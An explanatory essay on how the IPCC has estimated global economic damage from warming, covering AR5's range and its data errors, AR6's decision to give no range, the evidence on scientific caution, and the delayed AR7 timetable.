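Governments tend to treat the IPCC's assessments as the official view of climate change, although the IPCC only assesses research that others have published. In its fifth assessment report (AR5), published in 2014, it put the loss from about 2°C of further warming at 0.2 to 2.0 per cent of income. In its sixth (AR6), in 2022, it gave no range. Some critics think the IPCC habitually plays down the damage. Others suspect that it stopped giving numbers because they were too low to cause alarm.

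### The range from 2014

Ward (2022), a commentary from the Grantham Research Institute at the London School of Economics, reproduces the AR5 passage. The range spans one standard deviation on either side of an average loss of 1.1 per cent. Two standard deviations on either side would run from a gain of 0.7 per cent to a loss of 2.9 per cent. Both ranges measure how much the published estimates differed from one another, so they would not reveal an error common to all of them.

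AR5 called the estimates incomplete, said that many of the assumptions were disputable, and noted that many estimates left out tipping points and catastrophic changes. It also judged losses "more likely than not to be greater, rather than smaller, than this range". The more natural reading of this is that if the true loss lies outside the range, it is more likely to be above it than below. Some readers may take it as the stronger claim that the loss will probably exceed 2 per cent.

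It is easy to miss that the 2°C is additional warming. If AR5's authors counted it from 1986–2005, their usual reference period, the range refers to about 2.6°C above pre-industrial levels. Later estimates for roughly that much warming are mostly higher:

| Estimate | Warming | Loss of world output |
|---|---|---|
| AR5 | about 2.6°C | 0.2–2.0% |
| Tol, 2024 average | 2.5°C | 1.7% |
| DICE-2023 | 2.6°C | 2.3% |
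| CASGEM | 2.7°C | 6.3% |
| Burke, Hsiang and Miguel (scaled) | 2.7°C | 12% |
| Bilal and Känzig (scaled) | 2.7°C | 47% |

AR5's range looks slightly low compared with Tol's average and DICE, and far too low compared with the other estimates. All of these estimates appeared after AR5, so it could not have included them.

### Missing minus signs

The range drew on a chapter that Richard Tol helped to lead. In 2009, Tol pooled 14 estimates of total damage in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*. In a 2014 correction, he explained that two of the estimates were missing their minus signs, so his table showed losses as gains. One of these errors was also in the graph and the analysis behind it.

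With only 14 estimates, recording one loss of 2.5 per cent as a gain of 2.5 per cent shifts the average by about 0.36 percentage points, a third of the 1.1 per cent loss at the centre of AR5's range. Such an error can also change the shape of a fitted curve. Tol's original curve showed the world gaining from a small amount of warming. In the corrected data, the case for a net gain depended mostly on one of his own studies, which put the benefit of 1°C of warming at 2.3 per cent of GDP.

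The AR5 chapter used an updated version of the same dataset. Bob Ward, who wrote the 2022 commentary, was among the critics who pressed for corrections. Later in 2014 the IPCC amended the chapter and dropped a statement that moderate warming might be beneficial. The journal published a further correction in 2015, after readers found more mistakes. The summary for policymakers kept its range of 0.2 to 2.0 per cent.

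### Why the 2022 report gave no range

For AR6, Steven Rose and six co-authors reviewed global estimates of economic damage in a box reprinted in the IPCC's *Cross-Chapter Boxes and Cross-Working Group Boxes*. They plotted the percentage of world GDP lost at each level of warming, with separate panels for statistical estimates, structural models and meta-analyses. The vertical axis runs from a gain of 10 per cent to a loss of 80 per cent.

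The estimates already differ widely at about 1°C of warming, the level the world had then reached, and the spread grows with further warming. Statistical estimates are typically higher than structural ones and vary more. The meta-analyses seem to agree better with the structural models, but Rose and his co-authors warn that this depends on which studies the meta-analyses pool and how. None of the meta-analyses had addressed whether the estimates they combined were comparable.

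Rose and his co-authors thought that estimates from different kinds of study were not comparable. Statistical studies assume that past damage persists in a particular way, while structural models usually allow for more adaptation. The two kinds of study also represent future societies differently. Even two studies with the same damage model can disagree if they assume different regional patterns of warming or different amounts of sea-level rise.

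The spread of points within a single study can also mislead. For most studies in the chart, it reflects different assumptions about income and climate rather than uncertainty about how much harm the heat does, so a tight cluster of points is not necessarily a precise estimate. According to the IPCC's caption, the four points from Burke, Hsiang and Miguel's 2015 paper come from four regressions under a single scenario, while their 2018 points come from applying one of those regressions to several climate scenarios. The two sets appear in the same panel but show different kinds of uncertainty.

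The box concludes with high confidence that the estimates do not support a robust range, and with low confidence that damage could be higher than earlier estimates suggested. In IPCC reports, confidence is a grade for the quality of the evidence and how well it agrees. "Low confidence" here means that higher estimates existed but the IPCC could not tell how far to trust them, not that higher damage is unlikely.

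They also called the direction of past bias "unsettled", but they were referring to the social cost of carbon, not losses of GDP. In the same passage, they reported that newer methods had generally raised the social cost of carbon, in some cases tenfold. They didn't take this as proof that the older figures were too low, because many of the estimates were not robust and the newer methods were still hard to apply.

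AR6 did give some idea of scale. According to the chapter that contains the box, the loss of GDP in 2100 could exceed the losses in the 2008–2009 recession and the pandemic if warming is more than 4°C and there is little adaptation. World GDP fell by about 3 per cent in 2020, so a fairly small loss would fit this description. In the volume on cutting emissions, the IPCC concluded, with medium confidence, that the economic benefit of limiting warming to 2°C exceeds the cost in most of the studies it assessed.

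The IPCC seems right not to merge the estimates into one range. But it could have given a separate range for each method at 2, 3 and 4°C, with the same warnings. Readers can get roughly these ranges from the chart, but most policymakers read only the summary, which has no numbers for global damage.

### A welcome and a suspicion

Ward called the decision "a welcome, but belated, admission" that the published estimates are unreliable. He argued that opponents of climate action, such as Bjørn Lomborg, had seized on AR5's low figures and ignored the caveats.

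Ward also says that these figures are serious underestimates, and cites Nicholas Stern, who chairs his institute. Estimates can be both unreliable and too low if researchers know that the estimates leave out large harms, but the AR6 box supports only the claim that they are unreliable. Ward's statement that the report avoided any quantification is also a little too strong, since the box shows dozens of estimates in a plot.

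Tol has long thought that the IPCC overstates economic damage. He asked it to take his name off the AR5 summary because he considered the draft alarmist. He still pools estimates from different methods and reports an average, which AR6 declined to do. One argument for his approach is that a government setting a carbon tax needs a number, and will find a worse one elsewhere if the IPCC gives none. Something like this happened in 2024, when the central-bank network adopted the damage function from a single paper that its authors later retracted. An official range might not have prevented that, but supervisors could have compared the new loss estimates with it.

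Ward reports that the first draft of the AR6 volume cited Tol's newer work and that later drafts moved away from it. The IPCC may have dropped the numbers because they were low, but the change fits equally well with reviewers pointing out errors, which Ward says the newer work also contained. The decision also kept high figures out of the summary, including the 23 per cent loss from Burke and colleagues. If the IPCC had wanted to cause alarm, it could have published a range from 1 per cent to more than 20 per cent.

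### Evidence that the IPCC is cautious

Experts and governments review each IPCC report in three stages. Government delegates then approve the summary for policymakers line by line, as Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *62nd Session of the IPCC (IPCC-62)* (2025) explains. The IPCC has 195 member countries and works by consensus, so a few determined delegations can delay a sentence, and vaguer wording is often the easiest way to get agreement.

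Governments do not go through the underlying chapters line by line, so comparing a chapter with its summary gives a rough idea of how much they changed the summary. For global economic damage in AR6, the key sentences are almost the same in both. The chapter already includes the "low confidence" rating and the decision not to give a range. If these conclusions are too cautious, the researchers are mainly responsible. They may have anticipated what governments would accept, but there is no sign of that in the text.

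Several studies have examined whether climate scientists tend to be cautious more generally. The best known is *Climate change prediction* by Keynyn Brysse and colleagues (2013), who reviewed comparisons of earlier projections with later observations and examined particular cases, including Arctic ozone loss and the possible break-up of the West Antarctic ice sheet. They found that scientists had underestimated key changes more often than overestimated them, and called this "erring on the side of least drama". They attribute it to professional norms such as restraint and scepticism, which lead scientists to require more evidence for a dramatic claim than for a mild one.

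For example, Stefan Rahmstorf and colleagues reported in 2007 that the sea had risen by about 3.3 millimetres a year since 1993, while the IPCC's central projection was less than 2. But Brysse and colleagues did not take a random sample of predictions, so their study is good evidence that this kind of caution exists but weaker evidence of how common it is.

William Freudenburg and Violetta Muselli (2010) tried to measure the imbalance from newspaper reports of new climate research. The reported findings were more than 20 times as likely to suggest that the problem was worse than previously thought as to suggest that it was milder. Newspapers' preference for bad news probably inflates the ratio, but the preference would have to be very strong to explain all of it.

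Salvador Herrando-Pérez and colleagues (2019), in *Statistical Language Backs Conservatism in Climate-Change Assessments*, counted the IPCC's standard terms for confidence and likelihood in AR5's volume on physical science. The average confidence was "medium", and the average likelihood corresponded to "likely", which means a probability of at least two in three. They consider this remarkably conservative, but "medium" is the correct grade if the evidence is mixed. Showing a bias would require checking whether findings rated "likely" turn out to be true much more often than the term implies.

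*Betting on the best case* (2021), by Florian Jehn and colleagues, used software to count how often IPCC reports mention each level of warming, and found that they mention warming of 3°C or more much less often than its probability would justify. A follow-up in 2022 found that the focus had shifted further towards low temperatures. One likely reason is that governments asked for research on 1.5 and 2°C after the Paris Agreement. The neglect of higher temperatures is a problem because current policies would lead to almost 3°C. It leaves gaps in what is known about a hotter world, but it doesn't show that existing damage estimates for such a world are too low.

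### Evidence that it is not

*Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Zeke Hausfather and colleagues, 2020) examined 17 temperature projections published between 1970 and 2007, some from IPCC reports, and found no general tendency to project too much or too little warming. Ten matched the warming that followed, and 14 did after accounting for differences between the emissions and other influences that modellers had assumed and what actually happened. If the IPCC were cautious about everything, the planet should have warmed faster than its reports projected.

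The IPCC's heavy use of very high emissions scenarios also pushes its reports towards more alarming results. This and the finding by Jehn and colleagues can both be true, because many studies that use such scenarios report results for the middle of the century, when warming is only about 2.4°C even under SSP5-8.5. A report can therefore cite hundreds of these studies and still contain little about 4°C of warming.

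Caution therefore seems to vary by subject. Climate scientists have projected average temperature well but have underestimated some changes that are harder to model, such as those in ice sheets.

### From ice sheets to GDP

Almost all of this evidence concerns physical science. People often quote it in arguments about economic damage, where it is much less relevant because the researchers, methods and likely errors are different.

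Even a large error in the physical science may barely change the estimate of total economic damage. Rennert, Errickson and colleagues estimated a social cost of carbon of $185, of which sea-level rise accounts for only $2. If the sea rose 60 per cent faster than they assumed and the damage grew in proportion, the total would increase by about $1. Underestimating the risk to harvests could change the total far more.

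Even when researchers are not being cautious, structural estimates can be low because they omit harms that are hard to value, such as war. These omissions are a better reason than scientific caution to think that the structural estimates in AR5 and AR6 are too low, but the argument is weaker for statistical estimates, which already include any harm that past heat did to GDP.

Of the two best-documented data errors in this field, Tol's missing minus signs made the damage look smaller and the faulty figures for Uzbekistan made it look larger. Both got through peer review and into influential reports. Such errors are what one would expect from a small literature with too little checking, and they don't suggest a consistent bias.

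### AR7 has no publication date

Authors are drafting the seventh assessment report, but governments cannot agree on when to publish it. Their October 2026 meeting in Addis Ababa was the sixth in a row to end without a timetable, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026). One group of countries wants all three main volumes published in time for the second global stocktake, a review of progress under the Paris Agreement that ends in late 2028. India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia are among the most vocal supporters of waiting until after the stocktake to publish the volumes on impacts and on cutting emissions.

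The countries that want more time say a compressed schedule would burden poorer governments and make it harder for scientists from developing countries to contribute. Small island states, whose governments have even fewer staff, mostly want the faster schedule. One former IPCC author told Carbon Brief (*Ongoing failure to agree AR7 timeline is ‘unprecedented’ in IPCC history*, 2025) that refusing to set a deadline is a tactic for playing down climate science.

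By the end of the October meeting, delegates had narrowed the choice to four timetables (Bomzan, 2026, *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*). Governments would approve the volume on impacts, which covers economic damage, in July 2028 under two of them, September 2028 under another and April 2029 under the slowest.

The talks resumed online, and on 4 December the IPCC announced that governments had agreed a budget for 2027 but put off the timetable until a meeting in Singapore in March (Carbon Brief, *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks*, 2026). The IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, had warned in April that publishing everything by the end of 2028 would require a decision before the end of 2026. If he was right, at least one volume will now miss the stocktake. Robert Vautard, co-chair of the physical science group, called the IPCC's upbeat press release "misleading"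 because work can continue only under very difficult conditions.

Drafting has continued. According to IPCC (2026), expert review of the impacts volume was due to open in early October, and the report that combines all the volumes is due by late 2029. AR6 will therefore probably remain the IPCC's latest full assessment of economic damage until at least the middle of 2028, although it predates most of the estimates in the table above.

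Governments did agree on what the volumes should cover, in the IPCC's *Decision 8 Working Group Outlines* (2025). Skea said that even these negotiations had "some of the quality of an approval session". Under the IPCC's *Chapter Outlines of the Working Group II Contribution* (2026), the second chapter is to assess methods for estimating economic and non-economic losses and bring together the results, "including quantification, as appropriate". The volume will also have the IPCC's first chapters on adaptation finance and on responding to losses.

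The outline does not include the phrase "cost of inaction". It was a recurring topic in the 721 written survey responses summarised in the IPCC's *Chapter Outlines of the Working Group Contribution* (2025). Developed countries then asked for the finance chapter to include "costs of inaction", according to Third World Network. The omission suggests that negotiation has affected how the report will present economic damage. It probably doesn't restrict the authors much, because the words "as appropriate" leave them free to publish a range.

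That may be harder than it was for AR6, because estimates based on global temperature have greatly widened the overall spread. A single range covering all the estimates would now run from about 2 per cent to more than 50 per cent at 3°C. Such a range would be of little use, so separate ranges for each method would make even more sense than in 2022.
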